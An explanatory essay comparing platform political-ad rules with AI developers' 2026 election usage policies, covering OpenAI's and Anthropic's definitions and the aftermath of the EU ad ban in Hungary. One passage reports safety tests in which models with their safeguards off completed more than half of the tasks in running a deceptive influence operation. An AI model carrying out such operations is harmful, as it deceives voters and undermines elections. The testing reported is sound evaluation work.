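# What AI developers' election policies can learn from platform political ad rules

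## Platform ad rules and AI developers' election rules: the background

Most online political advertising runs through a few large companies, above all Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube. A political ad is a paid message about a candidate, a party or an election, and some rules also include ads about disputed social issues such as immigration. Few countries had laws for online political ads when the platforms began selling them in volume, and from 2018 the platforms wrote their own rules. Some banned political ads. Others limited how precisely advertisers could target them, or allowed them only if the payer's name and spending became public.

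AI developers now face similar choices. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell access to models that can write a fundraising email or a stump speech in seconds. Each publishes a usage policy, which sets out what people may use its models for and now covers elections. The US midterms of November 2026 were the second major American election since such tools became widely available. On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Anyone drafting a developer's election rules can draw on eight years of platform experience, but it is less clear how much of it applies, because platforms and developers handle a political message at different stages.

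### The platforms' rules, 2018 to 2025

In September 2017 Facebook disclosed that accounts linked to Russia had bought roughly 3,000 ads in the two years around the 2016 US election, many of them on divisive social issues. The company responded by introducing disclosure rules for political advertisers, starting in the United States in May 2018. Under the system described in Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), advertisers prove who they are and where they live, put a "paid for by" disclaimer on the ad, and accept that it will go into a public Ad Library with information about its targeting and cost. Twitter and Google opened their own ad archives in the summer of 2018.

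A year later, some platforms banned political ads. TikTok announced in early October 2019 that it would not take them, and at the end of that month Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced a ban that took effect on November 22. He argued that politicians should earn their reach rather than buy it. Google decided that November to keep election ads but limit their targeting to age, gender and location down to the postal code, first in Britain, then in the EU, and in the rest of the world from January 2020. Facebook declined to ban political ads or limit their targeting in this way.

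Twitter's ban lasted a little over three years. Under its new owner, Elon Musk, the company again allowed ads about causes in the United States in January 2023, and ads from candidates and parties that August. Other platforms moved toward bans in the EU. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads there before the EU's regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising (TTPA) took full effect on October 10, 2025. Meta announced the same step in July 2025, calling the regulation's requirements unworkable, and stopped delivering the ads on October 6. Meta kept its 2018 system outside the EU.

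### How an advertiser buys a political ad

To run an ad on a platform such as Facebook, an advertiser first opens an account and, if the platform requires it, proves an identity and an address. The advertiser then creates the ad, including the text, a picture or video, a link and the disclaimer. Next, the advertiser chooses an audience, which can be as broad as all adults in Ohio or narrowed by interests and behavior that the platform has inferred. A campaign can also upload email addresses or phone numbers from its own files. The platform matches these to accounts and may offer to add users who resemble the people on the list. Sending different messages to small groups or individuals chosen from such data is called microtargeting. Finally, the advertiser sets a budget and a goal, such as clicks, donations or views.

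The platform reviews the ad before it runs. Software handles most reviews and people handle a minority, but both check the finished ad, with the words and images that voters would see, and the platform knows which account submitted it.

An ad that passes review enters an auction, which the platform runs each time a user's screen has a free ad slot. On Meta's services, roughly speaking, the platform multiplies each bid by the estimated chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, then adds a score for the ad's quality. Suppose one campaign bids $10 for a click and the platform estimates a 1% chance of a click, while another bids $6 and has a 3% chance. If their quality scores are equal, the second ad wins despite its lower bid, because its expected value is 18 cents and the first ad's is 10 cents. The platform therefore helps decide who sees a message, even within the audience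 a campaign has chosen. It also counts the people who saw the ad and bills the advertiser, and the records of both make an ad library possible.

### How a campaign uses a model

The simplest way for a campaign to use an AI model is through a chat app such as ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Gemini. A staff member types a request, reads the draft, asks for changes and copies the result into an email program or hands it to the candidate. The developer holds the account details, the request, any attached files and every draft, but may not know that the user works for a campaign. Soon after OpenAI restated its campaign rules in January 2024, researchers at the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary paid ChatGPT account to make personalized campaign ads, which the rules forbade, in about five minutes. The trial was informal and OpenAI has since replaced the product several times, so it is better evidence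 of how campaigns can use a chat app than of how the rules are enforced today. Campaigns may also set rules for their own people. The *Sample AI Use Policy*, a template for campaign staff, makes whoever uses an AI tool responsible for its output.

A campaign with a programmer can use the developer interface, or API, which lets software send requests to the model automatically. A script might take each row of a voter file, insert the voter's age, town and past donations into a standing instruction, and pass the model's answer to a bulk-texting service. Ten thousand voters could each get a different text this way. The AI developer sees a long run of similar requests from one account, which is a useful warning sign, but the texting service belongs to another company. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits connecting campaign messaging to third-party distribution tools.

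A campaign may instead have no account with any AI developer, because it buys a fundraising or texting product from a vendor that built it on a developer's model. The vendor is then the developer's customer, and requests from many of the vendor's clients can arrive mixed together. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to the end users of such products and to customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and resellers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, but a vendor does not need that approval just for using a model to power a feature in its application.

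OpenAI once had stricter checks on applications built with its models. The changelog at the foot of its policies records an "App Review" process in 2022, and builders had to register their applications until November of that year. Just before ChatGPT made its models famous, OpenAI replaced this process with automated and manual monitoring for violations. App review was the closest thing an AI developer had to the check that a platform makes before an ad runs.

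The developer of an open-weight model may have no way to see how people use it. Anyone can download the parameters of Meta's Llama models, or of several models from the French company Mistral, and run them on their own machines. A license can still forbid some uses, but the developer cannot inspect the requests because they don't pass through its servers.

### Where the developers stand in late 2026

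OpenAI and Anthropic both began with bans. OpenAI (2024) did not let people build applications for political campaigning or lobbying, saying it was still working out how effective its tools might be for personalized persuasion. Anthropic (2024) prohibited using its products for campaigning and lobbying that May.

They have since moved apart. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced the general ban with narrower limits after users told the company that the ban hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. By April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) listed creating campaign content among the legitimate requests Claude should fulfill. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) loosened the rules further by dropping the one against personalized vote or campaign targeting, a change that Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake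 sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, highlighted for campaigns and marketers. The update also reported that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites, and it gathered the rules on such conduct into one section covering political and commercial deception. This version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) has been in effect since November 12.

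OpenAI has kept more of its original position. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) still prohibits "scaled campaign messaging", the company's term for campaign content produced or distributed in volume for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use OpenAI's tools for work that a person directs, such as internal briefings and translation.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is a short list of forbidden conduct, and the items that bear on elections prohibit conduct intended to deceive. Google has never prohibited campaigning as such. For most other companies, the best overview is *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, a June 2026 survey by the technology policy analyst Tim Bernard. Bernard (2026) found that only those three companies had issued public statements covering generative AI in that year's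 elections. His survey also included xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and now calls itself SpaceXSI. The company's *Terms of Service* (2026) bind users to a separate acceptable use policy.

| Developer | Position on campaign and election use | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prohibits scaled campaign messaging; allows human-directed campaign work; takes no political ads in ChatGPT | OpenAI, October 2026; OpenAI, November 2026 |
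| Anthropic | No general ban on campaign use; prohibits deceptive campaigns, impersonation, false election information and voter suppression | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Google | No general ban on campaign use; prohibits deceptive impersonation and deceptive claims about democratic processes | Google, December 2024 |
| Meta | Prohibits disinformation made with Llama; its 2026 election statement gives no safeguards for Meta AI or Llama | Bernard, June 2026 |
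| Microsoft | No apparent update for 2026; earlier commitments mainly on political deepfakes | Bernard, June 2026 |
| xAI (SpaceXSI) | No clear election policy as of June 2026 | Bernard, June 2026 |
| Perplexity | Prohibits use for political campaigns | Bernard, June 2026 |
| Mistral | Has an election-specific policy and some guardrails | Bernard, June 2026 |
| ElevenLabs (synthetic voices) | Has an election-specific policy and some guardrails | Bernard, June 2026 |

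The last six rows describe the situation five months before the midterms. Bernard pointed out that several companies had published their 2024 statements later in the year, so some entries may be out of date.

Even with that allowance, the developers' rules differ widely. A campaign that generated five hundred versions of an honest appeal for votes would break OpenAI's and Perplexity's rules, but neither Anthropic nor Google specifically prohibits this.

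### Distributing a message and producing one

Platforms can observe how a political ad is distributed because they sell the distribution, but AI developers generally lose track of a message after helping to write it. For example, a campaign might want to send retired teachers a short appeal about their pensions. If it runs the appeal as an ad on Facebook, Meta has the final text, the payer's name, the audience the campaign asked for, the number of people who saw the ad and the price. If the campaign writes the appeal with Claude, Anthropic has the request and perhaps a dozen drafts, possibly with a frank explanation of what the campaign hopes to achieve. Anthropic usually can't tell which draft the campaign used, whether anyone rewrote it, who paid to distribute it or who received it.

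OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT turned down over 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and three other politicians in the month before the 2024 US election. Nobody knows how many of those images would have reached voters, or how many of the users found another image generator. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found requests that broke its election rules in about 0.002% of them, or around five conversations. The analysis covered people using Claude.ai, the consumer app, so it would not include a vendor producing campaign texts through the API.

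The two businesses overlap, and Google and Meta are in both. OpenAI began selling ads in some of its consumer products in 2026. When it refuses political ads there, it is acting as a platform, so the platforms' experience applies directly. Developers can also sometimes track how their output is used and received elsewhere. OpenAI's investigators reported in November 2024 that they had seen no US election influence operation attract viral engagement or build a lasting audience using its models. Watermarks and signed metadata, together known as provenance data, let others identify an AI-made image later, though Bernard noted that a determined user can remove them.

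Agents may prove the most important exception. An agent is a model that carries out a task through software tools, and one with access to an email or social media account can send what it has written. Its developer can then see some of the distribution as well, which makes the developer more like a platform. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and run an influence operation (a coordinated and deceptive effort to sway opinion) without human prompting. The latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks when the safeguards were off, although Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

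For ordinary drafting, though, the difference casts doubt on several of the platforms' lessons, most clearly those about bans. Dorsey's argument was about bought reach, which Twitter could withhold because it controlled access to the audience. A developer that turns a campaign away withholds a writing tool, and the campaign can get another from a competitor or an open-weight model, or go back to its own copywriters. Evidence on how an ad ban affected the flow of political messages is therefore of little use in predicting what a ban on drafting would do. The platforms' experience of displacement, where a restricted activity moves elsewhere, probably matters more to developers than it did to the platforms.

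Limits on targeting are hard to apply to AI models for a different reason. Google could enforce its 2019 rule by removing targeting options from its own ad tools. An AI developer has no such control, because a campaign can sort its voters in a spreadsheet and ask the model only for twelve versions of a paragraph, without mentioning who will get each one.

Disclosure rules are even harder to apply to AI developers. An ad library entry has to show who paid for the ad, how much they spent and who the audience was, and a developer has none of this information for a draft its model writes. The developer does have the conversation, but publishing it would expose a campaign's private deliberations, including everything it decided not to use.

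The platforms' lessons about enforcement partly apply to AI developers. Anthropic relies on automated classifiers and a team of investigators, and the help page on Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a similar mix of automated systems and human review, which platforms also use for ads. But an ad reviewer can examine a finished ad and a registered advertiser, and a reviewer who sees only a request to an AI model has neither. A press secretary and a student with a civics assignment can send identical requests for a speech against a ballot measure, and that reviewer would have nothing to help tell them apart.

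Ad rules give the least guidance on a model's answers to voters' questions about an election. The 2018 system of identity checks, disclaimers and archives depends on there being an outside advertiser whom the platform can name, but these answers come from the developer's own product and no advertiser has bought them.

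## Defining what counts as political use

Before a company can ban, limit or label political material, it has to decide what is political. In 2018 and 2019, Facebook, Google and Twitter faced much the same kinds of ads, but each defined "political" differently.

Facebook chose the broadest definition, which covers "ads about social issues, elections or politics", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Researchers explain why they believe Facebook mishandles political ads* (2021). The policy applies to ads by or about a candidate, a party or a political figure, and to ads about an election, even if they only remind people to vote. It also applies to ads on social issues, which Facebook lists by country. The first US list, in 2018, had 20 subjects, from abortion and guns to infrastructure and "values". Facebook went beyond candidates because most of the Russia-linked ads didn't mention the election.

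Google's rule for "election ads" was much narrower. In the United States, it at first covered ads featuring a federal candidate or officeholder. In December 2019 Google added state-level candidates and officeholders, political parties, and measures that had qualified for a state ballot. An ad calling for stricter gun laws was not an election ad unless it featured a candidate or officeholder. A reviewer could apply this rule with a list of names, but it would have treated many of the Russian ads of 2016 as ordinary advertising.

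### Twitter's ban and the climate groups

Twitter began with a definition about as broad as Facebook's and banned the ads it covered. In his announcement, Dorsey included issue ads because advertisers could otherwise use them to get around a ban on candidate ads. The following week Elizabeth Warren, then running for the Democratic presidential nomination, objected that the policy would still let oil companies buy ads defending themselves while preventing groups fighting climate change from buying ads criticizing them.

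The objection rests on a real difference between the two kinds of advertiser. An oil company can improve its reputation by advertising its research into cleaner fuels, without mentioning any law. A climate group usually wants a new law, and if it asks for one in an ad, the ad is political under almost any definition that covers more than candidates.

Twitter published its final rules on November 15, and they partly addressed the complaint. They banned ads that referred to candidates, parties, officials, elections, legislation, regulation or court rulings, but allowed "cause-based" ads on subjects such as the environment and social equity. Advertisers needed Twitter's certification to run cause-based ads and could target them only coarsely. Companies could run them too, provided the ad's main purpose was not to bring about political or legal change.

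Twitter's rules still restricted climate groups more than oil companies, though they did not silence those groups completely. A charity could pay to promote a message about melting glaciers, but not one asking readers to call their senator about a climate bill. The rules also barred every American group organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, a common form for nonprofits that lobby, from advertising on any subject. The Sierra Club is such a group, so it could not advertise on Twitter, while ExxonMobil could.

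Facebook's definition was just as broad, but advertisers it covered could normally still run their ads after verifying their identity and adding a disclaimer. A company can use a broader definition when the consequence is a label rather than a ban. AI developers that prohibit campaign use are in Twitter's position, because they refuse requests that fall within the definition.

### Ads that Facebook caught by mistake

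Even with the lighter consequence, Facebook's definition caused trouble for advertisers who had no political purpose. Researchers at New York University and KU Leuven in Belgium audited more than 33 million ads from over 215,000 advertisers. Michigan Public reported that 55% of the US ads Facebook's own checks had detected as political were not political, including one for a new Ford pickup truck. Laura Edelson, a lead author, said Facebook had flagged ads because they showed a person in a mask or mentioned vaccines or COVID.

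Edelson blamed much of this on crude detection, which seemed to rely on keywords. Better software would have helped, but the definition made the task harder, because a subject can become political without any change in the ads about it. In 2018, an ad for a vaccination clinic would have been plainly nonpolitical. By 2021, vaccines were a partisan issue in the United States, and reviewers had to distinguish ads that took a side from those that only gave a clinic's time and place.

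Facebook responded by exempting government health bodies. The exemption protected a state health department but not a community group holding a weekend vaccine drive. Victor Le Pochat, the audit's other lead author, pointed out that Facebook might flag such a group's ad and then take it down. The definition became more important when Facebook suspended political ads in the United States around the 2020 election, because Facebook then used it to decide who could advertise at all.

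An AI developer that defines political use by subject can expect the same problem on a larger scale. People often ask chatbots about vaccines, immigration and taxes for school, for work or out of curiosity, and most of the answers will never be used in a message to voters.

### OpenAI's rule, item by item

OpenAI has changed where it draws the line on political use several times. According to a post on its developer forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, early versions of the policy prohibited political uses outright and gave fundraising emails as an example. After The New York Times contacted the company, Kim Malfacini, who had helped write the rules, told the newspaper that campaigns could use the tools for campaigning and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here."

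OpenAI's revised policy of March 2023 prohibited generating campaign materials in high volumes and building chatbots that campaigned. It also prohibited materials personalized to or aimed at specific demographics, a rule the Mozilla Foundation later quoted. The policy made an exception for "grassroots advocacy campaigns", as Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* noted.

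That exception soon proved hard to apply to FiscalNote, which sells data and software to lobbyists. The company announced that it would use ChatGPT to raise productivity in the "lobbying and advocacy industry". Semafor reported in May 2023 that OpenAI had told FiscalNote it could not advertise such a use, and FiscalNote replaced the claim with a note limiting ChatGPT to grassroots campaigns. One of its products, VoterVoice, helped well-funded interests send hundreds of millions of targeted messages to elected officials. OpenAI did not object to another, SmartCheck, which used ChatGPT to coach grassroots groups on their email campaigns. The same email could thus be acceptable or not depending on whether the group behind it counted as grassroots, which is hard to judge from a request to ChatGPT.

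By 2026 OpenAI's formal policy was again an outright ban, which Bernard quoted as prohibiting "any use for ... political campaigning" and contrasted with the company's more permissive election statement. OpenAI reconciles the two in a help article that limits "political campaigning" to campaign messaging at scale, whether the advocacy is direct or implied. A campaign manager who read only the formal policy would conclude that ChatGPT was off limits, even though the help article permits a good deal of a campaign office's work.

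Most of the permitted work never reaches voters. Staff may use OpenAI's models to prepare memos and event logistics, to summarize polls and public records for internal use, and to help with coding, cybersecurity and legal compliance. They may also analyze data to identify trends or to help with budgeting and policy development. The article also permits drafting speeches, scripts and talking points, and brainstorming slogans, as long as a person will deliver the words.

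OpenAI prohibits using its models for campaign emails, texts, direct messages, robocalls, push notifications, social media posts, comments and personalized ads. A campaign may not produce messages for individual voters or segments of voters "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". It may not use a model to decide which voter or donor should get which message, or run a chatbot or agent that talks to the public. The policy also bans fake endorsements, fake letters from voters and similar deceptions. These rules apply to every user, so the old exception for grassroots groups no longer exists.

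Under these rules, a message is acceptable if a person delivers it, but human review alone isn't enough. A phone script that 300 volunteers read to 50,000 voters seems permitted. A text message to 500 supporters seems prohibited, even if the candidate wrote half of it and checked the rest. OpenAI may think that using volunteers to make the calls limits how many voters a campaign can reach, which is plausible, but the article doesn't explain the choice.

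The treatment of a single email is less clear. The definition covers only "scaled" messaging, and OpenAI lists "everyday writing" as a permitted campaign use, yet the help article's examples of prohibited uses include campaign emails with no minimum number. When The Washington Post asked ChatGPT to write an email soliciting donations for a named candidate, it complied on some occasions and refused the same request later the same day, according to the excerpts in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). In another test, it declined to write fundraising texts aimed at mothers but offered to help with "general campaign fundraising language". That offer suggests a restriction based on targeting, which is narrower than the help article's.

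### Anthropic's move from subject to conduct

Anthropic's early rule depended on who the customer was. The company's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited businesses from using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and described campaigning as "targeted campaigns to influence the outcome of elections or referendums". The campaigning ban did not apply to individuals, though they still had to follow the general rules against deception and disinformation.

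The policy that took effect in June 2024 extended the ban to everyone and widened it. Nobody could use Claude to promote "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", including by asking for votes, money or public support. Facebook had worked from a list of issues, but Anthropic's text had none. Read literally, the policy prohibited a student's persuasive essay against the death penalty. It also combined a very broad definition with a ban, as Twitter had first proposed in 2019.

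Anthropic withdrew the rule for much the same reason that Twitter had softened its own. Both rules had stopped people they were not meant to stop. In August 2025 Anthropic said the broad ban had at first seemed appropriate "given the unknown risks of AI-generated content on influencing democratic processes". From September 15 that year, its policy prohibited political uses that were deceptive or disruptive, or that involved voter and campaign targeting. The company called such activity "misleading or invasive", and "invasive" presumably referred to targeting. The limit on targeting applied throughout the 2026 campaign, and the policy that dropped it took effect nine days after the midterms.

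In the section that remains, "Do Not Undermine Democratic Processes", Anthropic prohibits automated calls and messages to voters at scale if they "conceal their artificial origin". It also prohibits content that would "falsely appear to come from or on behalf of a real candidate", an election authority or a news outlet, among others. Users may not interfere with voting or vote counting, or discourage people from voting "through deception or intimidation". Under a neighboring section, which also covers commercial messages, users may not "misrepresent or intentionally conceal the sponsorship" of material meant to sway opinion.

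Most of these rules would make sense without a definition of politics. A fake grassroots group breaks the rules whether it supports a Senate candidate or a shampoo brand, so a reviewer does not have to decide whether the subject is political. This is a considerable advantage over the platforms' approach.

Anthropic's ban on "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts", which includes information about candidates and their policies, is also hard to apply because campaigns routinely exaggerate. An ad may charge that an opponent "voted to raise taxes twelve times" when eight of the votes were procedural, and the two parties will not agree on whether that is misleading. Facebook avoided such rulings in 2019 by exempting politicians' ads from its fact-checking program. Anthropic's policy has no such exemption, and a strict reading would prohibit a good share of normal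 campaign writing.

Anthropic has tried to define the boundary with examples. Its election tests in April 2026 paired 300 harmful requests with 300 legitimate ones, and it counted refusing a legitimate request as a failure too. Any developer could use a similar set to check whether its staff agree on what a rule means, preferably before training a model or classifier on their interpretation.

### A policy but not a post

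Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist who has advised campaigns on AI, thinks OpenAI's boundary is in the wrong place. According to Washington Post excerpts on Slashdot, it makes no sense to him that a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting that policy. The policy is arguably more consequential than the post, since it could become law.

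OpenAI can defend the distinction by pointing to how each text is used. The education policy goes to a candidate and perhaps a dozen advisers, who have to agree with it and then defend it in public. The post goes directly to voters. A staff member can get one post from ChatGPT in a few seconds, or a thousand, each for a different neighborhood, with little more effort. Copywriters' wages used to limit how many posts a campaign could produce. It's quite possible that nobody on the campaign reads all of them, and a journalist or an opponent would see only a few. On this view, the risk comes from volume and distribution, so a rule should restrict those and not thinking or drafting. OpenAI adds that its limits are meant to give the public and governments "more time to adapt to AI".

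This reply is a good reason to limit the thousand posts, but it gives little reason to refuse the first. OpenAI's list of prohibited items includes posts without stating a number. Audience size doesn't separate the two cases either, because a speech that ChatGPT helped to write may reach two million people on television. A developer that accepts the argument from volume could allow single posts and restrict bulk production, but it would have to choose a threshold and count requests that a campaign spreads over several days or accounts.

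Wilson has suggested basing the boundary on the user instead. In an earlier interview, *The case for more AI in politics*, he said he would start by permitting political use by properly registered campaigns and committees. Registration would give a developer something like the identity check that platforms require of advertisers. But it would also favor established organizations over a tenants' group or a first-time school board candidate, and it would not guarantee honesty.

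In the same interview, Wilson said campaigns got around the restrictions of the time by asking for a marketing email on a topic and then adding the appeal for money by hand. A filter for political words will miss this, and a rule based on volume would catch it only if the campaign did it often.

### Six requests under three rules

To see the differences, suppose a candidate for a state senate is running on preschool funding and everything in the requests below is honest. Five requests come from the campaign and one comes from a parents' group that supports no candidate. Facebook's definition applies only to paid ads, so the last column shows how Facebook would classify the material if someone paid to promote it.

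| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Facebook's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech for the candidate to give at a rally | Allows | Allows | Political: candidate |
| A fundraising email to 8,000 supporters | Prohibits | Allows | Political: candidate |
| A Spanish translation of the campaign's leaflet | Unclear | Allows | Political: candidate |
| Fifty variants of one ad for different groups of voters | Prohibits | Allows | Political: candidate |
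| The parents' group's petition to the legislature for more preschool places | Unclear: may count as lobbying | Allows | Political: social issue |
| A chatbot that answers voters' questions on the campaign's website | Prohibits | Allows if it discloses that it is an AI | Political: candidate, for an ad promoting the chatbot |

Facebook's definition counts all six examples in the table as political, which is tolerable because the usual consequence is a disclaimer and an entry in the Ad Library. A ban based on the same definition would block all six, and Anthropic's 2024 policy came close to doing that.

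OpenAI and Anthropic clearly agree only on the speech. They differ on the email and the fifty variants because OpenAI restricts volume, while Anthropic restricts deception. Anthropic has also changed how it treats the variants, which its 2025 policy would have prohibited if the campaign had tailored them to individual voters' data.

The companies differ on campaign chatbots for the same reason. OpenAI has enforced its position at least once. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips* reported that the company removed the account of a developer whose bot imitated Phillips, a Democratic candidate for president in 2024, and told Reuters that its rules prohibited both campaigning and impersonating people without consent. Anthropic would require a campaign's bot to disclose that it is an AI, either at the start of each chat or in the product's interface.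 A bot that passed itself off as the candidate would break Anthropic's rules too.

OpenAI names translation as permitted work, but it also tells campaigns to ask themselves whether they are building a workflow that "creates or adapts scaled messaging content". Translating a leaflet for 40,000 households would adapt scaled content. A campaign could reasonably read the rules either way, and the voters most affected would be those who don't read English well.

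Whether the petition counts as political depends on how a policy treats issue advocacy. Facebook counts it as political because education is on its list of issues. Google's definition of an election ad would exclude it because it features no candidate, party or ballot measure. Twitter's 2019 rules would probably have banned an ad that asked people to sign it. The petition also falls outside OpenAI's definition of campaigning, but OpenAI's usage policies prohibit lobbying too. The help article defines only campaigning, so the parents' group can't tell from it whether asking a legislature for preschool places is lobbying. A developer that prohibits both campaigning and lobbying needs to define both.

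## Banning campaign use outright

Once a company has decided what counts as political, it can ban all of it, as Twitter, TikTok and, in the EU, Meta and Google have done with ads. OpenAI's rule against scaled campaign messaging applies the same idea to an AI model.

A ban spares a company some hard decisions. A platform that accepts political ads has to check who is paying, publish the spending and decide what to do about lies. In 2019, Facebook exempted politicians' ads from fact-checking. To show what it would now accept, Elizabeth Warren bought an ad falsely announcing that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had endorsed Donald Trump. A platform without political ads doesn't have to choose between running such an ad and judging whether it is true. A ban also gives a company more time, which is why OpenAI started with one.

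Giving up political ads may not cost a platform much. Twitter's finance chief said the company had earned less than $3 million from them in the 2018 midterms. In the Irish Examiner's *Meta's ban on political ads will mean less transparency and more slop*, a former Facebook political ads representative says Facebook knew in 2019 that it was unlikely to earn enough from EU political ads to make them worthwhile.

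The first argument against a ban is that the company still has to define what it is banning. In *The Houdini Ads*, a brief from the Budapest research institute Political Capital, Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues (2025) pointed out that Meta and Google must still identify political ads in order to block them. A ban also takes a cheap tool away from candidates who have few others. In *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU*, Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online political ads, gives the example of a local candidate in Poland or Spain. That candidate could reach voters with a few hundred zlotys or euros of ads, but might need a videographer and a good deal of charisma to succeed with unpaid posts.

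Critics also expect displacement: paid influence will continue in forms that are harder to see. The platforms' bans allow some checking of that prediction.

### Twitter, TikTok and the pauses of 2020

Twitter's ban was a weak test of what happens when political ads are banned. Campaigns bought most of their online ads from Facebook and Google, so the ban shifted little ad spending, and candidates could still tweet for free. It showed that a platform can keep such a rule for years, but not what happens when the main sellers stop selling political ads.

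TikTok's longer ban had a gap from early on. In 2021 the Mozilla Foundation identified more than a dozen TikTok influencers who had undisclosed paid relationships with American political groups. Because the money went to the influencers, TikTok sold no ad that it could review. TikTok's rules treat paid endorsements by creators as political advertising, but to enforce this it has to find out about payments made outside the platform. In 2022 the company also began turning off advertising features for politicians' and parties' accounts.

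Temporary bans predate the one in the EU. Facebook and Google pulled political ads in Ireland in the last weeks before the 2018 abortion referendum, after reports that foreign groups were paying for some of them (Irish Times, 2025). Facebook's ban applied only to advertisers outside Ireland. Both companies soon replaced the ban with identity checks and public archives.

Facebook and Google paused political ads in the United States when the polls closed on November 3, 2020, to limit false claims about the results. Facebook had told advertisers to expect a pause of about a week, but it lasted until March 2021. Google lifted its pause on December 10, then imposed another for six weeks after the attack on the Capitol. Georgia held two runoffs on January 5 that decided control of the Senate, and campaigns there could not buy Facebook ads until mid-December, when the company made an exception.

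Facebook had also stopped accepting new political ads a week before the election, while letting existing ones continue. Its software then blocked some ads that campaigns had submitted in time. The Biden campaign said the fault stopped thousands of its ads and cost it more than $500,000 in expected donations. The New York University and KU Leuven audit also counted more than 70,000 political ads that ran despite the pause. An AI developer that plans to restrict campaign use for a few weeks would do well to decide beforehand what will end the restriction and whether it will cover a runoff.

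### Most declared ads disappeared in Hungary

The EU withdrawal was a much larger test, because the two biggest sellers of political ads, Google and Meta, stopped selling them there within two weeks of each other. Hungary was due to vote six months later. Fidesz, the party of the then prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had spent more on Google and Meta ads in the 2024 European elections than any other party in the EU. In the first nine months of 2025, political advertisers in Hungary spent about €10.6 million with the two companies, and government-affiliated actors paid 87% of it.

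Political Capital did much of the monitoring. It listed politicians and groups it already knew, looked up their ads in the platforms' public libraries and recorded whether the platform later classed the ads as political. *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a series of briefs for the European Commission by the civil liberties group Liberties, combined these counts with press reports and Liberties' own searches. *The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár et al., 2026), a joint study by Political Capital and the campaign group Alliance4Europe, followed four Facebook pages in one constituency. The three sets of findings overlap, so they do not independently confirm one another. They also concentrate on Facebook, partly because Google's library has no keyword search.

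Most political ads disappeared. In December 2025, Hunyadi and colleagues found that most major political advertisers either had no active ads or were running ads that were far less political, and that many former big spenders had disappeared altogether. Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026) reached the same conclusion after the election, though neither source gave a percentage.

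Government-affiliated advertisers spent about €1 million a month before the ban, and their spending probably fell sharply afterwards. The most prominent violator of the ban was the National Resistance Movement (NEM), a pro-government group that Political Capital describes as a Fidesz proxy. The institute estimates that NEM spent at least €200,000 on Meta's services from October 2025 to late March 2026, or about €35,000 a month. That is a minimum for a single advertiser, so comparing it with the earlier total exaggerates the fall.

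### Ads that ran despite the ban

NEM's ads promoted AI-generated videos, one of which showed the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, in a straitjacket. By early December, NEM had launched 76 ads for eight videos, and Meta had removed 47 of the ads. Ten of the 47 had run for less than an hour and 18 for at least a week. The most popular video had 28 million views, in a country of fewer than 10 million people, while a NEM video without advertising had 28,000. NEM may have paid to promote the videos it thought would do best, but that alone is unlikely to explain a thousandfold difference.

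Hunyadi and colleagues found political ads on Google under labels such as business, finance, and autos and vehicles. The Prime Minister's Cabinet Office ran an ad with the line "The West's puppets want to raise taxes", and Google filed one copy under beauty and personal care and another under arts and entertainment. The German broadcaster DW reported Fidesz videos labeled as jobs and education. Nobody has published a total for the mislabeled ads, but Liberties reported that Google had moved 60–70% of the ads it once labeled political into other categories. Political Capital thought the software might have made mistakes in a small language market, or Google might have narrowed its definition on purpose.

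The counts for Meta are better. They include an analysis of candidates' ads in January 2026, described in SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban*. Some ads in the table may appear in more than one row.

| Advertiser | Period | Ads | What Meta did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEM | October 2025 to March 2026 | 183 | Classed 84% as political, many only after they had reached large audiences | Liberties |
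| Three pages promoting the justice minister, Bence Tuzson | October 9, 2025 to January 26, 2026 | 1,257 | Classed 45 (4%) as political | Liberties |
| 14 Fidesz candidates | January 2026 | 181 | Classed as political and removed 19 | SEE Check |
| 20 Fidesz-affiliated pages | January 1 to February 11, 2026 | 456 | Classed 31% as political by February 13 and 71% by February 16 | Liberties |
| Four anonymous pages in Tuzson's constituency | January 16 to April 10, 2026 | 662 | Eventually classed most as political | Voltsichina and colleagues |

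The jump from 31% to 71% in three days suggests that Meta could recognize many of these ads once it looked again, but by then people had already seen them. The figure for the minister's pages may instead be low because those pages looked like local news and lifestyle outlets.

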